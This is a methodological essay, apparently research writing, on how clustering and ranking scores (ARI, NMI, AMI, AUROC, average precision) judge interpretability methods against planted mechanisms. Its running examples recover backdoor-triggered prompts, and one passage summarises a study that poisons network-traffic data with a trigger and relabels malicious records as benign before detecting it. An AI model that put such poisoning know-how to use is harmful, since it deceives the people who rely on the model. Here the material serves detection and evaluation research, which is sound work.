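Backdoor triggers usually appear in few of a model's inputs, and a circuit usually contains few of a network's edges. The common items largely determine several of the scores described so far.

The number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size, so the 90 ordinary prompts in the backdoor example form 89 times as many within-group pairs as the ten triggered ones.

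We can see how much this helps method C by keeping each method's errors the same and changing only the group sizes, to 50 ordinary and 50 triggered prompts. B still isolates every triggered prompt and splits the ordinary ones into three nearly equal piles. C still isolates half of the triggered prompts and leaves the rest with the ordinary ones.

| Ordinary / triggered | ARI of B | ARI of C | NMI of B | NMI of C |
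|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.154 | 0.605 | 0.397 | 0.494 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.662 | 0.244 | 0.716 | 0.344 |

When the groups are the same size, B easily beats C on both scores. As the triggered share rises from 10%, B overtakes C on NMI or AMI at about 15%, but on ARI only at about a third. C's lead on ARI therefore depends on the trigger being rare.

*Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019) shows that ARI is the harmonic mean of two averages, one over the planted groups and one over the recovered groups. For each planted group, the first average takes the share of its pairs that the method keeps together, corrected for chance, and weights it by the group's number of pairs. The second average does the same with the planted and recovered groups swapped. In the backdoor example, the triggered group has a weight of 1.1% in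 the average over planted groups.

One of their examples has 1,056 items in four groups of 200 and sixteen groups of 16. If a method recovers the four large groups but scatters the small ones so that no two members of the same group stay together, ARI is 0.97. If it recovers all sixteen small groups but mixes the large ones evenly, ARI is 0.14. The NMI scores are closer, at 0.70 and 0.54, but NMI is also higher for the method that lost sixteen of the twenty groups.

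### Why information scores give rare overlaps more weight

Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, explains the difference by comparing each cell of the contingency table with its chance level. Let p be the share of items that would fall in a cell if the two partitions were unrelated, and let δ be the actual share minus p. When every δ is small compared with its p, mutual information (with natural logarithms) is approximately

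MI ≈ ½ Σ δ²/p

With many items, the Rand index exceeds its chance level by approximately

4 Σ pδ + 2 Σ δ²

Dividing by p gives a surplus in a rare cell much more weight. In method C's table, δ is 0.045 or −0.045 in all four cells. The cell for triggered prompts in the small pile has a p of only 0.005, and it supplies 85% of the sum for MI. (Since δ is nine times p in that cell, the formula shows where the weight falls but does not give an accurate MI.)

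The Rand index has no such division, and its 4 Σ pδ term is largest when the surplus is in large cells. This term accounts for 0.130 of C's total surplus of 0.146, but only 0.058 of B's 0.101. Without it, B would have the larger surplus, at 0.043 compared with 0.016 for C.

Gates also constructs several answers to a key with groups of 60, 20 and 20, all with an ARI of 0.342. One answer has no pure piles and an NMI of 0.218. Another recovers one of the groups of 20 exactly but puts the other in a pile with 40 items from the large group, and its NMI is 0.598. NMI distinguishes answers that ARI scores equally, but the answer with the higher NMI is not always more useful. If the backdoor were the group mixed with those 40 items, an auditor would do better with the first answer, which puts 12 of that group's 20 items in a pile of 20.

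### Romano's advice and its limits

Romano and colleagues recommend AMI when the answer key has small groups and ARI when the planted groups are large and equal in size. They base both recommendations on the parameter q, which is 1 for AMI and 2 for ARI.

A lower q gives more credit for pure piles. In one example from Romano and colleagues, the key has three groups of 50. One answer puts a whole group in its own pile but misplaces 12 items between the other two. Another misplaces ten items, spread over all three piles. AMI, which has the lower q, scores the first answer higher (about 0.77 against 0.74), while ARI scores the second higher (0.81 against 0.79). Romano and colleagues argue that when a small group matters, a method should identify it precisely, so the credit for purity is appropriate. They illustrate this with groups of 10, 10, 10 and 70, but their claim that the purer answer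 is "arguably better" is a judgement, not an experimental result.

A lower q also favours answers with piles of unequal size, because their entropy is lower and the score divides by a smaller number. In the backdoor example, B's piles are all pure, but C's have much less entropy, and at q = 1 C's smaller divisor matters more than B's purity. Following the advice therefore reduces C's lead but doesn't reverse it.

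AMI can also be high when a method misses a rare group entirely. Suppose a model has three common behaviours, each affecting 300 prompts, and a backdoor affecting ten. A method recovers the three common groups but puts all ten triggered prompts in with one of them. Its ARI is 0.984 and its AMI is 0.978. Method C found half of its backdoor but scores much lower on both measures, because it had no other large groups to get right.

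### Small groups in two experiments

A physics experiment shows how this can hide a real improvement. In *Applying Gaussian Mixture Models to Track Reconstruction in Inelastic Scattering Experiments*, Arokiaraj, Latif and colleagues (2025) fire a beam of nickel nuclei through a chamber of helium gas. Occasionally a nickel nucleus strikes a helium nucleus, which recoils and leaves a short track beside the beam. The detector records points of charge, and a clustering algorithm groups them into tracks. In simulated collisions, the researchers know which particle produced each point.

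Recoiling nuclei sometimes change direction, and the algorithm then breaks their tracks into pieces. The team added a step that joins the pieces, but ARI hardly improved. They attribute this to the beam, which has many more points than the recoil and so accounts for most of the pairs of points that ARI counts. In an invented case with 500 beam points and a 40-point recoil track broken in half, ARI is 0.989 before the repair, so joining the halves can add only 0.011. NMI is 0.91 before the repair.

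Arokiaraj and colleagues therefore also measured the angle at which the helium nucleus recoils, which is what they wanted the tracks for. For the shortest tracks, their method estimated this angle more accurately than the standard method and reconstructed more of the collisions. The two methods' ARI scores differed only slightly. Both methods used the joining step, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

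Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) cluster backdoored samples directly in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*. Their network classifies records of computer traffic as benign or malicious from 121 features. They planted a trigger in 1% of the data by setting a packet's maximum "time to live" to 66, a value that never otherwise occurs, and relabelled the malicious records in that 1% as benign. In a second experiment, the trigger also set the minimum to 61.

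The network uses ReLU, so for any single input, its output before the last step is a linear function of the features. Multiplying each feature's slope by its value gives that feature's contribution to the prediction. The team computed these contributions for records that the network had classified as benign, compressed them into fewer dimensions, and ran a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters from the data. Both experiments gave two main clusters.

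| Experiment | Clean records, large cluster | Triggered records, large cluster | Clean records, small cluster | Triggered records, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 38,639 | 3 | 0 | 3,233 |
| Two features | 37,827 | 430 | 0 | 3,143 |

Høyheim and colleagues report these counts and the network's accuracy, but not ARI or AMI. The counts from the second experiment give an ARI of 0.92 and an AMI of 0.84. The small cluster contains 88% of the triggered records and no other records. Triggered records make up 8.6% of the total, so this experiment is only slightly more unbalanced than the example with 100 prompts.

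The 12% that the method missed would matter to someone who deleted the small cluster and retrained the network, because triggered records would still make up 1.1% of the remaining data, about the share that the team planted. But the small cluster was enough to find the trigger. Its records all had the same values for two features, and those features differed most between the clusters. The team then set weights connected to those features to zero, which raised the share of triggered malicious records that the network caught from none to about 90%. An ARI of 0.92 does not show that the missed records matter for retraining but not for finding the trigger.

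### Rare edges and AUROC

When a method ranks edges and few of them are true, AUROC can be high even though most of the top-ranked edges are false. Suppose a network has 1,000 candidate edges, 20 of them true, and a method places the true ones at every fifth position in its top 100. On average, about 42 of the 980 false edges rank above each true edge, so AUROC is 1 − 42/980, or about 0.96. But precision, the share of selected edges that are true, is only 0.20 in both the top 100 and the top 20, so a researcher who took the top 20 edges as the circuit would be wrong about 16 of them.

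Adding 9,000 false edges at the bottom of the ranking would raise AUROC to 0.996 but leave the top 100 unchanged. AUROC measures errors as a share of all false edges, so adding many easy ones hides the mistakes near the top.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of score. They trained a graph neural network, a network that takes graphs as input, on models with known circuits and tested it on 16 other models from InterpBench and a similar set they built. The median true circuit contained 5.7% of the edges.

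The graph network's median AUROC was 0.946. When it could select no more edges than the true circuit contained, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall (the share of true edges it found) was 0.462. ACDC, an older method that removes edges one at a time and checks the effect on the output, had a slightly lower AUROC but a precision of 0.708 and a recall of 0.562. Someone choosing between them by AUROC would have picked the graph network and got a less accurate circuit.

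The same paper contains another reversal, which came from changing the cutoffs used to compute AUROC rather than from rare edges. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of true edges selected against the share of false edges selected as the cutoff is relaxed. Tan and colleagues first drew this curve from ten fixed circuit sizes, ranging from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. A gradient-based method called EAP-IG came first by median AUROC, and ACDC came below the graph network. When they used every available cutoff instead, ACDC came first with 0.979, just ahead of EAP-IG with 0.975.

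Both evaluations used the same models, true circuits and proportions of true edges. The ranking changed because ten points joined by straight lines only approximate the full curve. Suppose a method perfectly ranks 110 edges, of which 16 are true. The fixed sizes include 11 and 22 edges but nothing in between, so the straight line cuts off a corner of the curve and the area is 0.990 instead of 1. That loss is larger than the final gap between ACDC and EAP-IG. It could occur just as easily if half the edges were true, and using more cutoffs would not correct for imbalance.

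Tan and colleagues prefer the fixed sizes because they can then compare every method on circuits of the same size. That is reasonable, but the resulting area depends on the choice of sizes. The full evaluation was not entirely uniform either, since ACDC had at most 16 cutoffs plus the two endpoints, while EAP-IG had one for every distinct score.

### What the remedies change

Average precision is the usual alternative to AUROC for rare edges. It averages the precision at each true edge's position in the ranking. In the invented ranking it is 0.20, and adding the 9,000 easy false edges doesn't change it, so it describes the top of the list much better than AUROC does.

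The drawback of average precision is that random guessing scores about as high as the share of true edges among the candidates, which depends on how the researcher chose them. *KINDLE* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters in a test of methods for finding which genes regulate which others. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, a close relative of average precision. On data from mouse embryonic stem cells, random guessing scored 0.083 among all possible links and 0.318 among only the links suggested by prior knowledge, while its AUROC stayed near 0.5. One method that used prior knowledge scored 0.253, three times the first chance level but below the second. Average precision for circuits should therefore be reported with the chance level and compared only between methods that rank the same edges.

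For groupings, one remedy is to give each planted group equal weight. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) presents this as a choice between weighting items equally, as clustering accuracy does, and weighting groups equally, as the pair-set index does. The pair-set index matches planted groups to recovered ones and divides each overlap by the size of the larger group in the pair. In the example with three common behaviours, those behaviours score 300/310, 1 and 1, and the backdoor scores 0 because it has no match. The average is 0.74, so missing the backdoor clearly lowers the score.

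As with Gagolewski's accuracy score, though, equal weights do not put B ahead of C. The average overlap for the two planted groups is 0.72 for C and 0.67 for B, even before any penalty for B's unmatched piles. Equal weights also make the score less stable, because moving one prompt in a group of ten changes the score as much as moving nine in a group of 90.

Fränti's first choice is a simpler measure, the centroid index, which counts how many groups a method has put in the wrong place. A generalized version works from the contingency table and would count the lost backdoor as one missing group. Fränti points out that the index does not count errors in individual items, so it could not measure how much of a group a method had found.

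Another remedy is to report each planted group separately. Warrens and van der Hoef's values do this, but they measure whether a group stays together, not whether it stays separate from other groups. The ten lost triggered prompts all ended up in the same pile, so their group would score a perfect 1. A rare group's recall should therefore be reported with the precision of the pile that contains it. For each group, the next table uses the pile with the highest F1.

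| Answer | Recall of triggered prompts | Precision of the pile | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Three common behaviours, backdoor lost | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

This gives the auditor's order of B, C and A, and it seems the best choice when a researcher planted one rare mechanism and wants to know whether a method found it. But it uses the planted labels to choose the pile, which an auditor could not do. It also ignores the rest of the answer, so B would still score 1 if it put each of the 90 ordinary prompts in its own pile.

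An experiment with auditors could settle the choice of score. Researchers would plant backdoors whose triggers appear in anywhere from half of the prompts to one in a thousand, then use several clustering methods to sort each model's prompts into piles. Auditors without the labels would read a fixed number of prompts from the piles and try to name the trigger. The best score would be the one whose ranking of the methods most reliably matched their auditors' success rates. The researchers would need to vary the number of piles separately from the rarity of the trigger, because B and C differ in how they divide the ordinary prompts as well as in how much of the rare group they find. They would also need to test both fixed phrases and broad topics as triggers. For circuits, the corresponding test would give researchers the same number of top-ranked edges from each method and measure how well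 the researchers predict the effects of changes to the network.

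## Answers that are finer or coarser than the planted one

A rare group complicated the comparison between methods B and C, so this example uses equal group sizes to isolate the effect of fineness. Suppose a researcher plants ten mechanisms in a network of 100 neurons, with ten neurons in each. One method splits every mechanism in half and returns 20 groups of five neurons, while another merges the mechanisms in pairs and returns five groups of 20.

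| Answer | ARI | NMI | AMI | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group split in half | 0.593 | 0.869 | 0.798 | 1.000 |
| Groups merged in pairs | 0.593 | 0.823 | 0.801 | 0.699 |

Splitting wrongly separates 250 pairs of neurons, and merging wrongly joins 500. Both still get the same ARI because the merged answer puts more pairs together, which doubles both its surplus over chance and the formula's denominator. The exact tie depends on these sizes. With 1,000 neurons in ten groups of 100, splitting would score 0.638 and merging 0.613.

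NMI slightly favours splitting, but not because it forgives needless detail. It can be rewritten as

NMI = 1 − [H(U|V) + H(V|U)] / [H(U) + H(V)]

where H(U|V) is the information about the planted labels that the answer loses and H(V|U) is the detail it adds. Halving every group adds one bit of detail, and merging in pairs loses one bit of information, so the numerator is 1 in both cases. The split answer scores higher only because its own entropy, H(V), is larger.

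Subtracting chance agreement removes this advantage. Random groups of five share 1.35 bits with the planted partition on average, while random groups of 20 share 0.31, so the two answers have almost the same AMI. With 1,000 neurons there is much less chance agreement to subtract, and the split answer once more has the higher AMI, about 0.86 to 0.82. Of the four scores, only homogeneity, which treats the planted labels as fixed, clearly separates the two answers.

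### Whether a split is an error

In *VampPrior Unleashed*, Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) defend the lenient view. They study a family of neural networks that compress data, such as pictures of clothes or measurements of single cells, into a few variables and cluster the result. They chose NMI over ARI because ARI penalizes splitting a true class almost as harshly as merging two classes. They argue that if a model only splits true classes, each cluster still determines the label of everything in it. None of their models is given the number of classes in advance, so a model that divides shirts by sleeve length, or a cell type by disease, may have found something real that the labels leave out.

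The argument supports homogeneity better than it supports NMI. A refinement keeps all the label information, but the added detail still lowers NMI, at the same rate per bit as lost information does. Stirn and colleagues saw this in models that used nearly all their available groups. NMI peaked at 10 to 20 groups and then fell steadily as the limit rose. Stirn and colleagues did not regard the fall as unfair. They called it a failure when two of these models spread three well-separated clusters over 40 groups, and they preferred a model that used exactly three.

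One objection to the lenient view is that a method which splits a mechanism into pieces has not found it. Switching off one of the recovered groups of five neurons leaves the other half of the mechanism running, and someone who reads the groups one at a time may never see that two of them belong together. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example from sparse autoencoders in which one latent detects commas and another detects question marks, but no latent represents punctuation in general. *C²R* (2026) states the ideal behind this objection, that each latent should correspond to exactly one meaningful feature.

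The two sides have different splits in mind, one that reflects a real distinction and one that is arbitrary. Dividing shirts by sleeve length and dividing them at random can produce the same contingency table if the pieces are the same size. ARI, NMI, AMI and homogeneity depend only on that table, so they cannot distinguish a discovery from an arbitrary split. To separate the two, the answer key would also have to contain the finer distinction.

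### Fineness in three interpretability studies

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, used a score that doesn't account for splitting. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and looked for output digits that it learned to get right at the same time. Their method, POLCA, divides each change in the model's error on a digit into parts, one for each of several directions in which the weights moved during training. It then clusters digits whose error fell in a similar way along one direction. The researchers could check whether any cluster had isolated the skill of carrying a 1, even though nobody had planted a mechanism for it, because arithmetic determines which digits need a carry.

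POLCA's reported "homogeneity" is 0.973, compared with 0.514 for clustering the ordinary error curves and 0.792 for an older method that attributes changes in error to individual weights. Homogeneity here means the highest proportion of carries in any single cluster, not the ratio in the table above. A method could therefore scatter the carries over dozens of clusters and still score 1 if one cluster contained only carries. Because the score uses only the best cluster, it also favours methods that return many clusters, and POLCA clusters the digits separately along as many as 50 directions.

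That advantage probably doesn't explain the result, because POLCA's second direction alone produced a cluster that was 90% carries. The score doesn't measure how many of the carries POLCA found. Before clustering along a direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard every digit on which the error rose along that direction, which removes 2,361 of 5,000 digits on average.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a finer clustering agreed better with the labels than one with as many clusters as labels. An attribution graph traces how a language model's internal features influence each other and the next word. Birardi and Paulo sort the features into four roles: those that fire on one particular word, on a family of related words, diffusely, or just before a word that they promote. To see whether these roles reflect natural groups, they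 clustered about 8,000 features by six measurements of their behaviour. ARI against the roles was about 0.51 with four clusters and about 0.62 with about ten, the number selected by a standard statistical criterion.

ARI can rise in this way, even though it penalizes splits, because the ten clusters need not be subdivisions of the four. Four clusters may cut across the boundaries between roles, while ten smaller ones can follow those boundaries closely enough to outweigh the penalty. One role also seems to contain two distinct populations of features. The algorithm may have changed from k-means to a Gaussian mixture when the number of clusters changed, but with four clusters the two gave almost the same ARI on each of the four data sets.

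These labels come from threshold rules that Birardi and Paulo wrote and refined on pilot examples, not from planted ground truth. The rules use much the same measurements as the clustering, so the two agree partly by construction. An ARI of 0.62 shows that the rules and the clusters group the features similarly, but it cannot show that the model has four roles, or ten.

The verdict on a circuit can depend on whether researchers compare its edges or what those edges do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must continue with D. The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control set. The researchers ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, three times for each set on each of five language models, producing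 75 circuits.

The circuits look specialized when compared edge by edge. In the largest model, circuits for different sets of words shared 37% of their combined edges on average, while circuits from repeated runs on the same set shared 39%. The gap is small, but it was statistically reliable in all five models. A researcher could take it to mean that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

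Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges do. They started from the edges common to all five sets of words, added the edges found for only one set, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other sets was 81–97% of the gain on the set where ACDC had found those edges. Only 1–2% of these supposedly specialized edges turned up in all three runs. Their explanation is that the model has several interchangeable routes, and small differences between the inputs can determine which ones ACDC keeps.

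The evaluation can also be coarser than the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges. This raised the accuracy of the common core by 0.22 to 0.85, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly complete.

### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

The same problem occurs in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a set of latents that barely overlap and together cover the inputs of the original, which is effectively a refinement. In feature absorption, a broad latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should, because a narrower latent fires instead. For instance,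 a latent for words starting with S may fail to fire on "short".

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that absorption is a case of splitting in which one piece is "none of the other subcategories". Suppose the planted feature "animal" is active on 100 inputs, and the planted feature "dog" is active on 40 of them. An SAE that absorbs has one latent for dogs and another for animals that are not dogs. As in any other split, the latents divide the animal inputs between them, in this case into groups of 40 and 60.

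Training rewards this arrangement. An SAE with one latent per planted feature needs two active latents for every dog and one for every other animal, or 1.4 on average. The absorbing SAE needs only one for any animal, because its dog latent points along the sum of the "animal" and "dog" directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the general result that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. The review cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in a wide range of SAEs, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones. Those rates rely on directions found by training classifiers, not on planted features.

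Absorption also shows that the same result can count as both splitting and merging. The SAE has split "animal" if we compare when the latents fire, but it has merged "animal" and "dog" into a single latent if we compare directions. The formal definitions in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) would count it as a merge. Researchers who report that an SAE splits or merges features therefore need to state which comparison they used. F1 depends on firing, and it is a perfect 1 for the dog latent and 0.75 for the animal latent.

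How finely an SAE divides things depends partly on its training settings. *HiPACE* (2026) works out when it becomes cheaper to represent several related features by the direction they have in common. Let k such features be active at once, let α be the size of what distinguishes each from the common direction, and let λ be the penalty for each active latent. Separate latents cost kλ. A single common latent costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the lost distinctions. The two are equal at

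λ = α²k / (k − 1)

and above that value the distinctions disappear. For three features with α = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.375. Confusingly, *HiPACE* calls this outcome absorption too, although here the broad concept survives and the narrow ones are lost.

An SAE's size can also affect whether it recovers a broad feature or only the narrower ones beneath it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict that a broad feature which disappears when a medium-sized SAE splits it should return in a larger one, alongside its narrower relatives. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that convert text into vectors, and compared the SAEs' latents with hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. Recovery of every level was best at one of the two largest sizes, and in some cases the broad features faded and then returned as size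 increased. Nobody planted these hierarchies, so the experiment cannot show that the models are built from such features, but it suggests that some splitting reflects an SAE's limited size rather than the structure of the model.

With planted features, researchers can count splits and merges separately. Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, made some of them active only when a partner was active, and trained 200 SAEs. None recovered all the features, and none merged any. Five of the 20 SAEs with 512 latents split a feature, meaning that two latents each had a cosine of at least 0.95 with it. In the rest, most latents were far from every planted feature, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect. So an SAE's answer can be wrong without being too fine or too coarse, and researchers could not tell from a single low score whether the answer was too fine, too coarse or wrong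 in some other way.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) record splits without forcing a one-to-one match. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the total squared activation, then find the smallest total movement that carries the weights of one SAE onto those of another, treating latents that rarely fire together as far apart. If a latent in one SAE corresponds to two equal halves in the other, half of its weight goes to each. Each half has an activation similarity of 0.71 with the original, so a strict matching threshold would reject both. In absorption, the share of the broad latent's weight that goes to the narrow one equals the share the broad latent has lost.

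The method compares two trained SAEs, but planted features could replace one of them. The fractions are exact only when the related latents are considered alone, because in a full SAE thousands of other latents compete for the same weight.

### Fixing or choosing the number of groups

One way to avoid the problem is to tell every method the planted number of groups. Stirn and colleagues do this in their single-cell tests, where k-means receives the true number of cell types. All methods then answer at the same fineness, and the score reflects where they draw the boundaries. But an auditor would not have that number. The right number of groups also doesn't guarantee the right fineness. A method told to divide the 100 prompts into two groups could split the ordinary prompts in half and leave the triggered ones with either half.

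Researchers can instead run a method at many settings. If they then report only its best score, they have used the planted answer to choose the setting, which Stirn and colleagues warn can introduce bias. For example, a method might sort the 100 neurons into five, ten or 20 groups, with ARI scores of 0.593, 1 and 0.593. Its best score is perfect, but researchers couldn't tell from its output alone that ten was the right number of groups. Plotting the score at every setting is more honest, and it shows how much a wrong choice would lower the score.

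Rules that do not use the labels can choose the number of clusters, but they disagree. On the features from attribution graphs, one rule gave eight clusters, another about ten, and a third 13.

Description length, the most principled of these rules, selects the grouping that allows the shortest complete description of the data. *K*-Means* (2025) counts log K bits per item to say which of K groups it belongs to, plus further bits to say how it differs from the group's centre. Going from 10 groups to 20 adds one bit per item, so it shortens the description only if the smaller groups save more than that on the differences. Both terms are needed because, as *Central Description Length (CDL) Clustering Validation Index* (2026) points out, a description length based only on how compact the groups are always favours the largest number of groups.

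*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applied the idea to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. The shortest description used features that look like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs learned features close to whole digits, and denser ones learned dots. Strokes are a sensible level of detail for explaining how digits are built, but a researcher whose answer key was the ten digits would mark them as splits.

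In parameter decomposition, which breaks a network's weights into mechanisms, description length still leaves part of the choice to the researcher. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* weighs the number of active components against their complexity with a parameter, α, which it describes as setting the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0, all the components merge into a single mechanism, the whole network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar trade-off to decide which pieces of different weight matrices belong together. Instead of picking an arbitrary number of groups, the researcher picks a weighting between two kinds of complexity, and the planted mechanisms need not be the shortest description at any particular weighting.

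The remaining option is to plant several levels and score answers against each. Suppose the 100 neurons form five systems of 20, each system contains two mechanisms of ten, and each mechanism contains two parts of five. The table gives the ARI of three answers at each level.

| Answer | Five systems | Ten mechanisms | Twenty parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten mechanisms | 0.593 | 1.000 | 0.593 |
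| The twenty parts | 0.301 | 0.593 | 1.000 |
| Each mechanism cut in half arbitrarily | 0.301 | 0.593 | 0.375 |

In the last row, each half contains three neurons from one part and two from the other. Against the ten mechanisms, this answer ties with the one that found the real parts. At the finest level, the answer with the real parts scores 1.000 and the mixed one scores 0.375. This settles the dispute over sleeve lengths for any distinction the researchers thought to plant. A planted hierarchy is therefore the best of the four remedies, provided that researchers report the score at every level, not just the highest score. It also takes the most work, and a method may still find real structure below the finest planted level.

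### Testing the pieces by intervention

A task can be described as a hierarchy without the network using that hierarchy. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. One was to copy a word from the prompt and the other was to answer from a memorized table, and a cue at the start of the prompt indicated which rule applied. Seven of the transformers learned both rules. In six of these, switching off the attention heads in the later layers damaged only the copying, and switching off the MLPs in those layers damaged only the memorized answers, so the two rules used different parts of the network.

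Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule produced an average gain on the other rule of −6% of the gain on their own. For the word-frequency circuits, the lowest such figure was 81%. The transfer test can therefore distinguish two mechanisms from one mechanism that a method has described in two ways.

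The test would fail on a mechanism with consecutive steps. Copying has two steps. Some attention heads record which word came before each position, and others use that record to find what to copy. Neither set of heads can replace the other, so the test would classify them as separate mechanisms, although copying needs both. Switching off each set in turn would show the connection, because copying would stop in both cases.

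One experiment could combine these tests to choose between the scores. Researchers would train some models in which one mechanism handles two kinds of input and others in which each kind has its own mechanism, and confirm the difference by switching components off. They would then run several grouping methods without specifying the number of groups. For each planted mechanism, they would switch off the recovered group that matches it best and measure how much of the behaviour remains and how much other behaviour is lost. If switching off one piece of a split mechanism leaves most of its behaviour intact, a score for people who want to remove mechanisms should penalize splits heavily, as ARI does. If it usually disables the whole mechanism, homogeneity would be the better score.

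## What should count as chance agreement

ARI and AMI both define chance with the permutation model, which shuffles the method's labels but keeps every group at its observed size. Gates and Ahn compare this model with two others and find that the choice of model can change which answers look best and which look better than chance.

### Three models of chance

The second model fixes only the number of groups, K, and treats every partition of the N items into K groups as equally likely. The third treats every partition of the N items as equally likely, regardless of how many groups it has.

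The expected Rand index has the same form in all three. Let p be the probability that a random pair is together in the planted partition, and r the probability that it is together in the method's answer. If the two partitions are unrelated,

E(RI) = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

| What the model fixes | Probability that a pair is together | Approximation for large N |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | P/M for the planted partition, Q/M for the answer | – |
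| Number of groups, K | S(N − 1, K) / S(N, K) | 1/K |
| Nothing but N | B(N − 1) / B(N) | (log N)/N |

S(N, K) is the number of ways to divide N items into K groups, and B(N) is the number of ways to divide them into any number of groups. The ratios follow because we can list every partition that keeps two given items together by setting one of them aside, dividing the other N − 1 items, and then adding the item we set aside to its partner's group.

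A researcher who planted the ground truth has no reason to treat it as random. Gates and Ahn therefore add one-sided versions, which keep p at its true value, P/M, and randomize only the method's answer. This makes no difference for the permutation model. The table shows the score, (RI − E(RI)) / (1 − E(RI)), for the backdoor example under all five versions.

| Method | Sizes fixed (ARI) | Number fixed, one-sided | Number fixed, two-sided | Any partition, one-sided | Any partition, two-sided |
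|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.636 | 0.772 | −1.77 |
| B | 0.154 | 0.172 | −0.091 | 0.315 | −7.30 |
| C | 0.605 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.880 | −0.46 |

Only the first two columns give Method A a score of zero, although it found nothing. The two-sided fixed-number model replaces the planted 90/10 split with random divisions into two groups, nearly all of them close to 50/50, which lowers the expected score for putting everything in one group. In the last column, all three methods score below chance because the expected RI is 0.934. A random partition of 100 items has about 29 groups on average, so two such partitions both separate most pairs.

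The one-sided any-partition model subtracts the same amount from every answer, so it ranks the methods exactly as the uncorrected Rand index does, with A ahead of B. Gates and Ahn point out that the two-sided version has the same property. The one-sided model therefore can't correct the index's bias toward coarse answers here.

With mutual information, the choice of chance model can change which two partitions count as most alike. Gates and Ahn compare four partitions of 20 items. W has four groups of five, and X is W with one item moved. Y has ten equal groups, and Z has ten unequal ones. W and X are the closest pair, and AMI with the usual arithmetic mean ranks them first. Under the any-partition model, Y and Z rank first. W and X share 1.8 bits and could share at most 2, because W has only four groups. Y and Z can share more because they have more groups, and Y has 3.3 bits of entropy.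 The any-partition model subtracts and divides by the same amounts for every pair, so this advantage remains. With the Rand index, W and X stay first under all the models, and only the order of the other pairs changes.

### Methods that choose their own group sizes

Gates and Ahn advise researchers to calculate chance agreement by holding fixed whatever the clustering method holds fixed. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, produces a preset number of groups, but their sizes can vary. Gates and Ahn ran it 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, and almost every run produced different group sizes. The permutation model holds each run's group sizes fixed, so they cannot count for or against the run. Scores under the one-sided fixed-number model were consistently lower than ARI, and most runs changed rank.

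The same change can move a result from better than chance to worse than chance. For 35 studies of gene activity in tumours, Gates and Ahn compared the groups from hierarchical clustering with the known tissue types. Seven results, including some with an ARI above 0.4, were better than chance under the permutation model but worse than chance under the one-sided fixed-number model. Three changed in the opposite direction.

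Gates and Ahn conclude too quickly that the permutation model misjudged the seven, because the one-sided fixed-number model can give a negative score to a method that found a real mechanism. Suppose a network has four planted mechanisms of 25 neurons each, and a method returns four groups: 24 neurons from the first mechanism, two single neurons from the fourth, and the other 74 neurons together. The method has isolated one mechanism almost perfectly. Its ARI is 0.30, but its score under the one-sided fixed-number model is −0.04. Random divisions into four groups tend to be nearly equal in size, so by chance they correctly separate many pairs of neurons from different mechanisms. The method separates fewer such pairs because it puts 74 neurons in one group.

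An experiment by Gates and Ahn shows the same sensitivity. They took 1,000 items in 50 equal groups and randomly reassigned them over a million steps, in a way that made the group sizes increasingly unequal. ARI against the original grouping stayed near zero, but the fixed-number score fell as the sizes became more unequal, even though assignment was random throughout.

The permutation model tests whether the right items are in each group, given the group sizes. The fixed-number model also tests whether the sizes are right. The permutation model seems the better default for a researcher who wants to know whether a method found a planted mechanism, even though no method works by shuffling labels.

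Many interpretability methods choose both the number and the sizes of their groups, and none of the three models describes these methods well. The any-partition model lets both vary, but it divides 100 prompts into 29 groups on average, which few methods would do. Gates and Ahn suggest replacing the uniform distribution with one inferred from the groupings that a method produces.

### When the average is not zero

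The adjustment is mainly meant to make scores average zero under chance, but it may not do so with a model fitted to the data in this way. Lippitt and colleagues prove that an adjusted score averages zero if the expected value and the maximum in its formula are the same for every table the model of chance can generate. The permutation model meets this condition by keeping the group sizes fixed, and Gates and Ahn's uniform models meet it by not using the observed sizes.

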